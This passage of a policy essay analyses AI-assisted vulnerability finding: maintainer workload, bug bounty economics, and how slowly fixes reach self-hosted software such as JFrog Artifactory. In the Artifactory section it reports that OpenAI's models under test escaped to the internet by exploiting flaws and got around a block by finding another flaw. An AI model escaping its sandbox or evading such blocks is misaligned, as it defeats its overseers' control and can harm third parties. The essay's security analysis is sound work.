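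Results from actual projects are more encouraging. Trail of Bits' *Issues found* covers an AI-assisted effort across 70 open-source codebases. Of 2,036 potential bugs reported, the projects had merged fixes for 466, or 23%, and another 213 fixes were awaiting a decision. The merged share is nearly twice the patched share on Anthropic's dashboard, perhaps partly because many of the Trail of Bits reports came with a fix. The comparison is rough because the two programs cover different projects and periods.

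Trail of Bits doesn't say how many of the fixes a model wrote. A project may also accept a fix that is incomplete. Mierczuk and colleagues examined two patches from OpenAI's Patch the Planet program and concluded that their own tools would have helped reveal the patches' limitations. At curl, some patches that came with Anthropic's reports were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to study the report and write the fix.

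AI patches are useful as drafts, but maintainers still have to decide whether to accept them. Anthropic told 1Password that patches should be verified by running the software, not just by reading the code, and that experts should have the final say. An evaluator can do much of the verification before sending a patch by checking that the original attack fails, trying variations on it, and running the project's own tests to see whether anything else has broken. The maintainer can then concentrate on whether the change suits the project, which is hard for outsiders to judge.

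### Agreed pacing and opt-in scanning

Finders can also avoid overloading a project by agreeing with its maintainers on how many reports to send, as Anthropic's rules require for large numbers. Suppose a project can handle five reports a week. If 45 arrive at once, the last will wait about nine weeks, and a serious flaw may be anywhere in the pile. If the finder sends five a week, starting with the worst, the maintainers reach the serious flaws first and can complain about poor reports before the rest arrive.

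Pacing reports does not increase the project's capacity, however. The other 40 flaws still wait, but now the finder knows about them and the maintainer doesn't. By September, Garrity had counted 18 flaws that projects patched before Anthropic reported them, and an attacker could also find a flaw during the delay. A finder should therefore hold back low-severity findings but never delay a critical one to keep to a schedule. This works only if the severity ratings are reliable, so a person should check them first.

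The other remedy is to let maintainers choose to receive more reports. Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner because it could not review its findings fast enough (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Maintainers of important projects can sign up for free, regular scans and receive results that no human has reviewed. Anthropic recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws (*OSS Scanner*).

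This was the service that sent curl its 45 reports. The maintainers had asked for them, but the batch still took a lot of work. Stenberg spread the reports over several days to ease the load on the team, and 11 of the bugs were still unfixed about two weeks after the email arrived. Nobody at curl had yet looked at the 23 findings in the batch that Anthropic had labeled as ordinary bugs. Because the vulnerabilities were so minor, Stenberg may reconsider taking part if later batches are similar.

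VulnCheck rightly complains that OSS Scanner shifts validation to maintainers. But curl's maintainers agreed to this and can leave, while maintainers who receive unrequested reports have no such choice. Stenberg thought that others with similar tools would probably have found and reported the same problems separately. Getting the reports from one source at least makes duplicates easier to sort out. Curl now handles minor vulnerabilities in public, so outsiders can help assess and fix them, though this would be too risky for serious ones.

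Consent is less useful for projects that are already struggling. They have good reason not to sign up, and some of them maintain software that many people rely on. A finder needs to send these projects fewer reports and do more of the work on each, including writing the fix.

Most evaluators could easily do this for the flaws they find by accident. The four testing efforts counted earlier found 62 unreported flaws in total, fewer than Anthropic's models find in a day. Even a small project can usually handle one or two reports if the evaluator has confirmed the flaw on the newest version, removed duplicates, and included a short test case and a tested patch.

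## Who pays: bug bounties when finding flaws is cheap

Confirming a flaw and testing a patch take hours of skilled work, and the fourth premise requires someone to pay for that work. The best-established way to pay outsiders for security work is the bug bounty, a reward for reporting valid flaws under published rules. But bounties mostly reward finding flaws, which AI has made cheap.

### Why finders take part

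Bounty programs usually pay more for more severe flaws. A program gains from any reward smaller than the harm a report prevents, but it has to offer enough to make the search worthwhile. Finders who care only about money take part when

*v* × *R* > *c*,

where *v* is the chance that the program accepts a report, *R* is the reward, and *c* is the cost of searching and writing the report.

Suppose a bounty program pays $1,000 for each accepted report. If a report takes ten hours of work worth $50 an hour, the finder needs at least a 50% chance of acceptance to break even. If an AI model cuts the cost of a report to $20, the finder can break even when 49 out of 50 reports are wrong. The program still has to pay for checking all 50.

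Now suppose this program used to receive 100 reports a year, 60 of them valid, and spends $100 on checking each one. AI brings in another 1,000 reports. They might be weak, with only 5% valid, or as good as the old ones:

| | Before AI | 1,000 weak reports added | 1,000 good reports added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid reports | 60 | 110 | 660 |
| False reports | 40 | 990 | 440 |
| Rewards | $60,000 | $110,000 | $660,000 |
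| Checking | $10,000 | $110,000 | $110,000 |
| Cost per valid flaw | $1,167 | $2,000 | $1,167 |

If the new reports are weak, the program spends an extra $150,000 to learn of 50 more flaws, or $3,000 each. If they are good, each flaw costs the same as before, but the total bill is 11 times as high and the engineers have 660 flaws to fix.

Lower rewards would save the program money but are a poor way to keep out weak reports. To make a $20 search unprofitable when its report has less than a 50% chance of acceptance, the program would have to cut the reward to $40. Skilled people whose searches still cost $500 would then have no financial reason to take part, so the program would lose them before it lost the automated searches.

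A $50 fee per report would work better. A finder who spends $20 on a search would need a 7% chance of being right to break even, up from 2%. Cutting the reward to $286 would have the same effect, but the fee would matter little to a finder who is usually right. However, Stenberg rejected a fee for curl because international payments and refund disputes create work, and because a fee would keep out some people with real findings.

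A program can also raise *v* directly by inviting only finders with a good record. If its engineers already have more valid reports than they can fix, closing may be sensible, since paying for more reports would not get more flaws fixed.

### curl without a bounty

Curl started its bounty in 2019, and the Internet Bug Bounty, a pool funded by software companies, paid the rewards. Over almost seven years, finders received more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 per vulnerability. The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell from above 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that about a fifth of that year's submissions were "AI slop".

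Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. Stenberg gave three reasons: AI reports of invented flaws, worse reports from humans, and finders who put more effort into making a flaw sound critical than into improving curl. The project also left HackerOne, a company that hosts bounty programs, but returned in March because GitHub's reporting system lacked features it needed. It did not bring back the rewards (*curl security moves again*, 2026).

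In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote in April that curl was receiving reports at about double the 2025 rate and that 15–16% of them described real vulnerabilities. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, almost as many as in all the years it ran the bounty. Paying the old average reward for each of the 81 would have cost about $93,000.

The end of the bounty may not explain the better quality, because AI models improved over the same months. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including the Linux kernel and Python, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. Money alone doesn't explain the earlier flood of reports either. In HackerOne's figures, reports to Ruby, Node.js and Rails, which also paid bounties, stayed flat or declined slightly while curl's rose sharply.

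The curl case does show that people will report flaws without payment. Finders may want credit for a CVE, publicity for an AI tool, or safer software, and even a small benefit of this kind is enough when a search costs almost nothing.

### Lower rewards for most finders, higher ones for a few

The Internet Bug Bounty has stopped taking new submissions. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, 80% of its payouts had gone to finding flaws and 20% to fixing them. HackerOne said that AI was expanding discovery and that the balance between finding flaws and the capacity to fix them had changed. Node.js then paused its own bounty because the Internet Bug Bounty had funded its rewards, according to *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

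In May 2026, the Internet Bug Bounty also cut its rewards, as Lyons (2026) reported in *HackerOne takes an axe to its bug bounty rewards*:

| Severity | Old reward | New reward | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | $9,250 | $2,257 | 76% |
| High | $4,429 | $1,009 | 77% |
| Medium | $1,843 | $297 | 84% |

The same budget now covers about four critical flaws instead of one, or six medium ones. At least one finder who had reported a flaw months earlier received the lower rate. Changes like this make it risky to spend weeks on a difficult search, because the finder can't be sure of *R* at the start.

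On July 27, GitHub cut its public bug bounty rewards by at least half and reserved its top rewards for an invite-only tier, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A critical flaw now earns $10,000 in the public program, down from $20,000 to $30,000 or more, while the invite-only tier pays $30,000 or more. Reports filed before the change keep the old terms. In *Raising the bar*, GitHub tells newcomers to include a working demonstration of the flaw and says that one validated finding is worth more than ten speculative ones. Mozilla also raised its requirements for quality and novelty in March (*Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026*).

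Google went further in October and stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty. Markovic (2026) attributes the decision to a surge of invalid AI-generated reports (*AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). The pause runs until the end of the year, and Google plans an update in early 2027 (BriefTea, *Google paused bug bounty program until year-end due to overwhelming AI reports*).

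The complaint about invalid reports contrasts with curl's experience. Stenberg says invented reports have practically disappeared there since the spring. One difference is that Google was paying, which makes it worthwhile to send reports that are unlikely to be accepted. Bugcrowd, whose clients also pay, had a similar problem in March, when submissions more than quadrupled in three weeks and most were false alarms or poor AI-generated findings (Computing, *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*). The comparison is only suggestive, because the programs cover very different software and attract different finders.

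Still, bounty programs as a whole continue to pay out. HackerOne counted $81 million in payouts across all programs, up 13% in a year, according to SecurityBrief US. Fully autonomous agents had submitted more than 560 valid reports with a 49% success rate, much better than curl's average, so automated reports are not necessarily poor. In November, OpenAI raised its top reward, for exceptional critical flaws, to nearly $172,000 (Ticong, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, 2026).

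Programs could also make checking reports cheaper. HackenProof, another bounty platform, now handles 70% of submissions without a human reviewer, according to CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026). In the earlier example, cutting the cost of a check from $100 to $10 would lower the cost per valid flaw to $1,100, even with the weak reports, but engineers would still have 660 valid flaws to fix.

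### What AI finds earn and cost

A skilled team can earn good money by searching for flaws with AI. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) describes SLYP, an agent that looks for flaws in Windows components without access to their source code. SLYP found 39 zero-days. The team reported them all to Microsoft and received 23 CVEs and $203,000, or about $5,200 per flaw and $8,800 per CVE.

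The team also compared SLYP with ordinary coding agents on a set of Windows components with 64 vulnerable functions. SLYP found all 64, OpenAI's Codex found 61 and Anthropic's Claude Code found 49. But SLYP produced a crash that proved the flaw in 67.5% of cases, while the ordinary agents produced none until the team gave them its specialized tools. For software like this, a bounty program that requires proof could keep out many reports that took little effort. That may not last, since Stenberg says that for curl, producing a demonstration now takes "just a prompt or two".

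*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) estimates search costs from Anthropic's published figures. One campaign with Mythos Preview took 1,000 runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, the average cost per finding was at most about $417 to $833. The run that found the campaign's best-known flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the finder has to count the cost of all 1,000.

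These figures cover only computing, not the people who check the results. For Anthropic's first Firefox search, Pesoli and colleagues assumed that checking each of the 112 reports took half an hour to two hours at $100 to $250 an hour. That comes to $255 to $2,545 for each of the 22 vulnerabilities Mozilla accepted. They also assumed computing costs of $227 to $909 per vulnerability. The high ends of the two ranges add up to about $3,450, which is less than the average Windows award.

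However, this comparison leaves out the cost of building the tools. SLYP and its tool servers contain more than 28,000 lines of code. At $100 an hour, $203,000 pays for about one person's working year, so the first search may not have made much profit. Later searches with the same tools should cost far less.

Attack tools sell for much more. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days and up to $3 million for Chrome. But brokers pay these prices for exclusive, reliable access to a target, which may require several flaws and months of work to get past its defenses. Anthropic's model built two crude Firefox exploits for about $4,000, but they worked only in a test version with security features removed. Someone who reports a cheaply found flaw for a bounty therefore hasn't necessarily given up a multimillion-dollar sale.

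### Repair as the scarce good

Pesoli and colleagues argue that AI has moved the shortage from finding flaws to repairing them. Their term "bugonomics" refers to how the value of a flaw changes as some stages of handling it become cheaper. They divide the cost of each accepted fix roughly as follows:

cost per accepted fix = (*G* + *V* + *P* + *T*) / *N*,

where *G* is the cost of generating candidate flaws, *V* of validating them, *P* of preparing tests and patches, *T* of the recipient's review and release work, and *N* is the number of real vulnerabilities that recipients fix.

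Suppose a search produces 100 candidates, 20 of them real flaws. Generating the candidates costs $10,000, validating them $15,000, preparing repairs $20,000, and reviewing and releasing the repairs $20,000. Each fix costs $3,250. If the model became free, each fix would still cost $2,750. If the free model also produced twice as many candidates for the same 20 real flaws, validation would cost twice as much and each fix would cost $3,500, more than at the start.

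A finder who stops after generating candidate flaws leaves most of the work to someone else, often an unpaid maintainer. Pesoli and colleagues therefore want the organization running the search to pay for validating the flaw and preparing a repair before it sends a report. They also expect bounty programs to pay more for reports with reliable tests and patch guidance, and less for unverified suspicions. They would judge a search by accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time.

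The argument fits the backlog at Anthropic and the cuts at the Internet Bug Bounty, but it is less clear that the capacity to write repairs will stay scarce. AI can already generate patches easily, and the hard part in 1Password's test was telling the clean ones from the bad. The shortage may therefore narrow to people who understand a project well enough to approve a change.

This also makes it risky to offer bounties for patches instead. If an attempted patch costs $3 and the reward is $500, sending one is worthwhile whenever its chance of being accepted is above 0.6%, so bad patches would flood maintainers just as bad reports did. It would be safer to pay maintainers for their time, regardless of how many reports or patches they accept.

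Pesoli and colleagues acknowledge that their cost ranges are illustrative and that well-funded organizations are more likely to publish successful searches than failed ones. Two of the three work at Bynario, whose work they cite as an early example of AI-assisted flaw-finding, so they have some interest in companies paying for more of it. But the central point doesn't depend on exact prices, only on maintainers' time growing more slowly than the supply of reports, as curl and Anthropic's partners have experienced.

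### Whether evaluators should accept bounties

A bounty gives evaluators a reason to report flaws promptly and to write reports that the vendor will accept. University teams may need the money to cover costs. The size of an award also shows how serious the vendor thinks the flaw is. Google, for example, paid for only one of the two V8 flaws from SEC-bench Pro. Bounty rules can also offer some legal protection, whether or not the finder keeps the money.

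The main drawback of bounties is that they influence which software evaluators test, and the software left untested may need the help more. A team that depends on awards has a reason to test Windows, where the average was $5,200 per flaw, and to avoid curl, which pays nothing.

Evaluators could also crowd out human finders. Suppose a program has $100,000 a year and pays $5,000 for each of 20 flaws. If an AI developer reports another 20 and the budget stays the same, the average award falls to $2,500. People who spend $3,000 to find each flaw will then give up, although they might have found flaws that models miss. Pesoli and colleagues note that mistakes in a program's logic, such as letting the wrong user approve a payment, are harder to search for systematically than memory errors. The program would also depend on a developer that could stop searching at any time.

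A large AI developer doesn't need a bounty of a few thousand dollars to report a flaw, so it should generally decline the money or pass it on. If a program's budget is fixed, declining leaves more for human finders. If the vendor is as rich as Google, accepting the award and giving it to an open-source project that is struggling with repairs would do more good. A university team can reasonably keep its awards if it chooses its targets before looking at the rewards and discloses what it received.

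### Who could bear the cost of repair

Vendors of commercial software should pay to fix it, because they sell the product and control the code. Deciding who should pay is harder for open-source software, because the people who can repair it often earn nothing from the companies that use it.

Large users have the most to gain from repairs, but each can wait for another to pay. Suppose a repair costs $50,000 and spares each of 1,000 companies an expected loss of $500. Together they would save $500,000, ten times the cost, but any company that paid for the repair alone would lose money.

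In May 2026, Stenberg asked companies that depend on curl to buy support contracts so the project could pay more developers. Curl then stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July but promised to keep supporting paying customers. According to *What the bliss taught us* (2026), no new customers signed up. Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried. They may also have expected curl's maintainers to return in August and fix everything for free, which is more or less what happened.

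A shared fund avoids this problem if enough companies contribute. The Internet Bug Bounty was such a fund, but its pause shows how easily projects can lose support they don't control. A replacement could spend most of its money on maintainers' salaries instead of on finding flaws, and commit funding for several years so that a project can hire someone.

AI developers also have a strong responsibility, since they sell the tools that increase the number of reports. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) observe in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that responsibility for such tools is spread among model providers, toolmakers, users and maintainers. Each of them can therefore argue that someone else should pay. Charging for each report would be a bad solution, because finders could avoid the charge by not reporting flaws. Developers could instead contribute according to how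 much they earn from their models, whether or not they report any flaws.

Governments can make everyone contribute through taxes, so companies don't wait for each other to pay. They also have an interest in software that hospitals and public services use but no vendor supports. However, government budgets are slow, political priorities change, and maintainers may distrust money from agencies that want to keep some flaws secret. Grants should therefore give the funding agency no right to see unpatched flaws early.

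Evaluators can pay to fix the flaws they find by accident without waiting for any of these arrangements. If it takes 20 hours to validate a flaw, prepare a patch and help the maintainer release it, the work on the 62 flaws from the four testing efforts would cost $124,000 to $310,000 at the hourly rates that Pesoli and colleagues use. The teams could include that in the cost of testing. The same work on all 5,087 reports that Anthropic had sent by November would cost about $10 million to $25 million, which a large AI company can afford but the volunteers who receive the reports cannot.

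## How long fixes take to reach self-hosted software

A fix protects only the machines that have it. The fifth premise is that users install fixes before attackers strike, and whether they do depends largely on who runs the software. A vendor that offers its product as a cloud service can update every customer at once. Customers who host the software have to install the fix themselves, and many take weeks.

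Self-hosted software can run on a company's own premises or on machines rented from a cloud provider. The security firm SOCRadar points out that customers who rent the machines still have to update the software.

### Why operators wait

Most of the reasons for delay apply to Artifactory, a JFrog product that companies use to store software packages and distribute them to their developers. Developers can't fetch packages while the server restarts, so operators tend to schedule upgrades for a quiet hour. A large company may also have copies that one team set up years ago and everyone else has forgotten. JFrog can't warn the operators of copies it doesn't know about.

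Operators also worry that an upgrade will break something, and sometimes one does. JFrog's *Artifactory 7.117.8 Self-Hosted* (2025) describes a release that contained a security fix but also tried to download files from an outside web address. JFrog advised customers whose networks block that address not to install the release, so those customers had to go without the fix or find another way to get it.

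Old versions cause further delay. Vendors often maintain several versions, called branches, so that customers can get fixes without switching to the newest one. *JFrog Patched Every Supported Artifactory Branch in a Day* (Bissett, 2026) explains that JFrog supports each self-hosted branch for 18 months. When JFrog fixed a critical flaw in August 2026, it released new versions for six branches. Branches 7.104 and older were on neither the list of affected versions nor the list of fixed ones, so their operators couldn't tell whether those versions were safe or JFrog had stopped checking them.

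Attackers can work out a flaw from its fix, so operators who are slow to install the fix are in more danger after its release than before.

### The Artifactory fixes of summer 2026

Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models reached the internet through flaws in a self-hosted copy of Artifactory, which OpenAI ran so that models under test could install packages. OpenAI reported one flaw to JFrog on July 6, 2026, and blocked the vulnerable functions on its copy. Two days later, the models were exploiting a different flaw.

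OpenAI announced the incident on July 21 without naming Artifactory. JFrog published its advisories on July 27. It said in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) that it had already protected cloud customers and had told self-hosted customers to upgrade. JFrog completed the last steps quickly, reserving a CVE number for one of the flaws on July 23 and publishing it four days later, according to MITRE's public record, *Potential path traversal leading to unauthorized file writes* (2026).

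JFrog also wrote that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event". JFrog's team was working directly with OpenAI, whereas other self-hosted customers didn't get their advisories until three weeks after OpenAI's first report and couldn't start planning an upgrade before then.

Accounts differ on how many flaws JFrog fixed. JFrog published 13 CVEs on July 27, nine of which it fixed in version 7.161.15 and four in earlier releases. Thrive, an IT services company, counts only the eight that JFrog credited to OpenAI.

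It is less clear which flaws the models used. NCSC-NL, the Dutch government's cybersecurity center, listed the same 13 on July 31 and wrote that an OpenAI model had exploited them. That is probably too broad. JFrog declined to say which ones the models had combined, and The Stack names a flaw, CVE-2026-66384, that JFrog did not publish until August 12. It was one of 30 that JFrog added to its list in August:

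| Advisories published | New CVEs | Version needed on the newest branch |
|---|---|---|
| July 27 | 13 | 7.161.15 |
| August 12 | 25 | 7.161.16 |
| August 25 | 4 | 7.161.19 |
| August 28 | 1 | 7.161.20 |

An operator who wanted every fix had to upgrade four times in 32 days. One who installed the July version immediately was still exposed to CVE-2026-66384 until they installed the next version. According to Intruder's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026), CISA added this flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on August 27. OpenAI had published its technical report on the incident the day before, so the listing may refer to the models' own attack.

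There seems to be no public count of how many self-hosted copies received these fixes, but some evidently didn't. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) notes that CISA added two more of the flaws to its list on September 11. JFrog had published one 46 days earlier and the other 30. Attackers had probably found copies that lacked fixes several weeks old, although the attacks may have begun well before the listing.

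Which branches get a fix also matters. For CVE-2026-42016, one of the two flaws, JFrog lists 7.133.11 as the first safe version. Operators on the older 7.125 branch, which JFrog still supported, apparently had to move to a newer branch for the fix.

### Four days from fix to attack

On Friday, August 28, JFrog released the fix for CVE-2026-82329, a flaw that could give an attacker administrator rights without a password. It had already protected its cloud customers. The Stack reported that by Tuesday, September 1, attackers were using the flaw against decoy servers run by the security firm watchTowr. *Critical JFrog Artifactory Vulnerability Reportedly Exploited in the Wild* (Kovacs, 2026) also reported that attacks began within days of disclosure. CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on September 2. An operator who didn't work weekends had one full working day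 between the release and the first reported attacks.

Nobody has said publicly how this flaw was found. The Stack notes that JFrog credited no finder and that OpenAI's technical report doesn't mention the flaw. It therefore can't be attributed to OpenAI's evaluation, although the attention Artifactory received that summer may have led someone to find it.

The fix seems to have helped attackers. The Stack reports that comparing the old and new versions, along with a public demonstration, pointed to the cause. Fastly, which filters web traffic for its customers, saw activity grow from low-level probing to mass scanning. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-82329* (2026), CISA classifies the attack as automatable, so attackers did not need to pick targets one by one.

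A break-in at one operator can also harm people who have never run Artifactory but install packages from that operator. *OpenInfra Europe's JFrog Artifactory instance breached, packages potentially compromised* (Zorz, 2026) describes a September attack on an open-source organization's self-hosted copy. Anyone who had installed packages from that server had reason to check them, even if their own systems were up to date.

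### What the measurements show

Verizon's annual breach report has some of the best recent figures on how quickly organizations patch. The figures cover flaws on CISA's exploited list, which should be the most urgent ones. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), about 13,000 organizations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

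The patching data came from Qualys, a company that scans its customers' systems for flaws. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, says Qualys analyzed more than a billion anonymized records covering four years of Verizon's reports. These records show whether a flaw is still present on a system, which makes them a much better measure of patching speed than companies' own estimates.

The 43-day median presumably covers only the flaws that organizations finished fixing, which would make patching look faster than it is. It can't be the median for all the flaws if organizations fully fixed only 26% of them, because more than half would have no completion date. Companies that pay for scanning are also probably better at patching than those that don't.

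However, a "full" fix is a strict standard. A company that has patched all its internet-facing servers but missed one test machine presumably counts as unfinished, even though it has removed most of the danger.

Fixes have slowed partly because there are more flaws to patch. According to CyberScoop, Verizon's researchers concluded that organizations often have too many vulnerabilities and too little time to patch them all. The median organization had 16 flaws from CISA's list to fix, up from 11. Security Point Break (2026) reports that organizations fixed about 30% more instances of flaws in 2025 than in 2024, but the number of instances rose by 78%, to 527 million. Help Net Security notes that these data predate the surge in AI-assisted flaw-finding, so patching routines will add reports to a system already falling behind.

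Internet scans can cover organizations that aren't customers of any scanning company. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks, used 30 months of data from Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, to study how quickly exploited flaws get patched worldwide. The study's author cautioned that detailed conclusions would require longer and deeper research.

Such scans can't always tell whether a server has the fix or is a decoy. Shadowserver's *Media Coverage* quotes an August 2026 report that the group, which scans the internet for vulnerable systems, could see more than 12,100 Zimbra email servers. Nobody knew how many were decoys or already had the fix for a flaw under attack. For an earlier Zimbra flaw, Shadowserver's *CRITICAL* explains that the group relied only on the software's build date and warned of false positives.

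Scans of the public internet also miss servers behind a firewall, where careful operators keep Artifactory. Such scans would therefore count mainly the less careful operators and give no information about a copy like OpenAI's, where the attackers were already inside the network.

### How much is still exposed when attacks begin

A simple model shows what patching speed means for a flaw like CVE-2026-82329. If half of the remaining copies get the fix every *h* days, the share still exposed after *t* days is

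2^(−*t*/*h*).

With a half-life of 30 days, 2^(−4/30) is about 0.91. When attacks begin on day four, 91% of copies are still exposed.

The table shows results for different half-lives. Its last column gives the average number of days a copy stays exposed after attacks begin on day four, counting copies already fixed by then as zero.

| Half-life | Exposed after 1 day | After 4 days | After 30 days | Average days under threat |
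|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 79% | 40% | 0.1% | 2 |
| 7 days | 91% | 67% | 5% | 7 |
| 30 days | 98% | 91% | 50% | 39 |
| 43 days | 98% | 94% | 62% | 58 |
| 90 days | 99% | 97% | 79% | 126 |

Ordinary improvements in patching do little to protect users from the first wave of attacks. Cutting the half-life of unpatched copies from 90 days to 30 lowers the share exposed on day four only from 97% to 91%. Protecting half of all copies by then would require a half-life of four days. But the cut from 90 days to 30 reduces the average time under threat by more than two-thirds, which matters a great deal if attackers need weeks to work through their targets.

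Attacks can also begin sooner. Censys' *The cPanel Situation Is…* describes a flaw in cPanel, a program for managing web servers, that several groups appear to have exploited within 24 hours of its disclosure in April 2026. Even if the number of unpatched copies halved every three days, 79% would still be exposed after one day.

Real patching doesn't follow this curve exactly. CISO Platform reports from the Verizon data that 60–70% of exploited flaws were still open after seven days, whereas the 30-day half-life predicts 85%. If organizations patched at a steady rate that week, about 75–82% of copies would have been exposed on day four. Some operators evidently patch within days while others take months, so the model overstates exposure at the start and understates it later. The 91% estimate is probably too high for a widely publicized flaw, but even at the lower figures, attacks reach most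 copies before the fix does.

Slow patching also affects when an evaluator should publish details. If the number of unpatched copies halves every 30 days, about 35% still lack the fix 45 days after its release. OpenAI's technical report, which describes how the models attacked Artifactory, came out 14 days after JFrog published CVE-2026-66384. At that rate, 72% of copies would still have been exposed. A skilled attacker could have worked out much of the attack from the fixes, but OpenAI could have held back some technical detail until later without weakening its account of what went wrong.

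### When a fix makes users less safe for a while

Under the first section's rule, reporting is better if *p* > *q* × *u*, where *p* is the chance that attackers would have found and used the flaw anyway. In that section's example, 30% of copies lacked the fix, so *p* had to exceed 15%. If 91% lack the fix and nothing else changes, *p* has to exceed about 46%. The case for reporting flaws in self-hosted software therefore depends much more on how likely attackers are to find them by themselves.

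That rule applies to a single moment, though, and the danger changes over time. Suppose that publishing the fix raises an unpatched copy's daily risk tenfold, and that attacks start immediately. The average risk across all copies then stays above its old level until 90% of them have the fix. That takes about 100 days with a 30-day half-life and 23 days with a 7-day one.

Over the whole period, publishing the flaw does as much total harm as keeping it secret for 433 days with the 30-day half-life, or 101 days with the 7-day half-life. Secrecy could therefore be better for users if the software will go out of use within a year and nobody else is likely to find the flaw. If a published flaw is 100 times as dangerous as a secret one, the 433 days become almost 12 years.

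This comparison assumes that the flaw would otherwise disappear without becoming public. If somebody else would eventually have published it, users would face the dangerous period anyway, and waiting would only add days of risk while the flaw stayed secret. Publication by somebody else is the more likely outcome for popular software that many people now search with AI. For a little-used product close to retirement, it's reasonable to ask the vendor to remove the vulnerable feature in a routine update or help customers switch to something else before anyone publishes details.

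The average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. An operator who installs the fix on the first day is safer immediately, while one running an unsupported branch may be worse off for years. Slow operators are partly responsible for their own risk, but the people whose data they hold usually have no say in when the software is patched.

### Shortening the lag

Automatic updates are the surest way to shorten the lag. Firefox, for example, needs only a restart. They are harder to use for a server that a whole company depends on, since a bad update could stop everyone's work. A vendor could limit automatic installation to releases that contain only security fixes. Operators would have less to test, and those who still wanted to approve each update could turn the feature off.

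Backports, which are fixes adapted for older branches, let operators avoid a larger and riskier upgrade. JFrog fixed CVE-2026-82329 in all six supported branches on the same day. But support for the oldest branch, 7.111, ended on October 23, so its operators had only eight weeks before they needed a larger upgrade to keep receiving fixes.

Operators can often apply a temporary protection sooner than a fix. For CVE-2026-82329, JFrog offered a workaround that involved changing one settings file and restarting, and Fastly gave its customers a filter that blocks attacks before they reach the server. Such measures protect only against the flaw they target. When OpenAI blocked the vulnerable functions in July, it believed it had solved the problem and resumed training, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Its models got around the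 block by finding another flaw. Temporary protections are most useful for covering the days until an operator can upgrade.

Governments can also set deadlines. In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and allowed them to put off less dangerous ones. FedRAMP (2026), the government's program for approving cloud services, lists the four criteria the order takes into account: public exposure, known exploitation, whether attackers can automate the attack, and its technical impact. CyberScoop reports that agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four and must check whether anyone has already broken in. According to Inside Privacy, CISA cited AI's effect on the number of flaws as one reason for the order and encourages everyone else to adopt similar rules.

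Letting agencies postpone minor fixes makes sense when they have far more flaws than they can handle. But known exploitation is one of the criteria for the shortest deadline, so that deadline tends to start after attacks have begun. Agencies had until September 5 to fix CVE-2026-82329, eight days after the patch and four days after the first reported attacks. Intruder's *CVE-2026-42016* (2026) lists a due date of September 25 for that flaw, 60 days after JFrog's advisory.

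Operators must also check for intruders, because a fix doesn't remove anyone who got in earlier. Attackers who used CVE-2026-82329 created administrator credentials that could still work after the upgrade. An operator who patched on day ten therefore also had to search the server's logs and replace its credentials. The server counts as safe in figures on patch uptake even if the operator skipped these steps.

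A vendor can announce the date of an important release a week ahead, without giving details of the flaw, so that operators can reserve time to upgrade. This takes little effort and could save days. The vendor can also combine fixes. If JFrog had released its August 25 and August 28 fixes together, operators could have upgraded once instead of twice. Delaying a critical fix to include minor ones would be a mistake, but a vendor can often hold minor fixes until the critical one is ready.

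Evaluators have little control over any of this, but when they report a flaw they can ask whether customers host the product themselves, which branches will get the fix, and whether there is a temporary protection to publish with it. The answers will differ even among the few dozen flaws that evaluations have found by accident. Google can send a V8 fix to most Chrome users automatically, while a fix for Soft Serve helps only when the people who run it upgrade their servers. For products that people host themselves, evaluators should wait longer before publishing technical details, and should first ask the vendor how many copies have the fix. Many vendors could estimate this number from the copies that check for updates, and publishing it would provide the figure that was missing in the Artifactory case.

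## Testing on systems that belong to other people

A test on someone else's server can interrupt a business or expose customers' data, while a test that goes wrong on a private copy of the software harms nobody else. The sixth premise is that a patching routine would not make unauthorized testing more common. In 2026 several AI tests reached other people's systems without permission, and one of them found flaws that the vendor was glad to learn about.

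### Whose system it is and what the owner allows

Before testing a live target, an evaluator has to know whose system it is and what the owner has allowed. The answers settle most cases:

| Case | Whose system | What the owner allows | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading open-source code | None involved | Anyone may read and run the code | Yes |
| Attacking one's own copy | The evaluator's | Whatever the evaluator decides | Yes, if the copy is isolated |
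| Testing a live service under a bounty program | Someone else's | Tests that follow the program's rules | Yes, within the rules |
| Testing a live service without permission | Someone else's | Ordinary use only | No |
| Reaching outsiders by accident | Someone else's | Ordinary use only | No, even if nobody meant it |

Open-source licenses cover the code but not the servers that run it. An evaluator who finds a flaw in an email program is not allowed to try exploiting the flaw on a hospital's email server to see whether the hospital is exposed.

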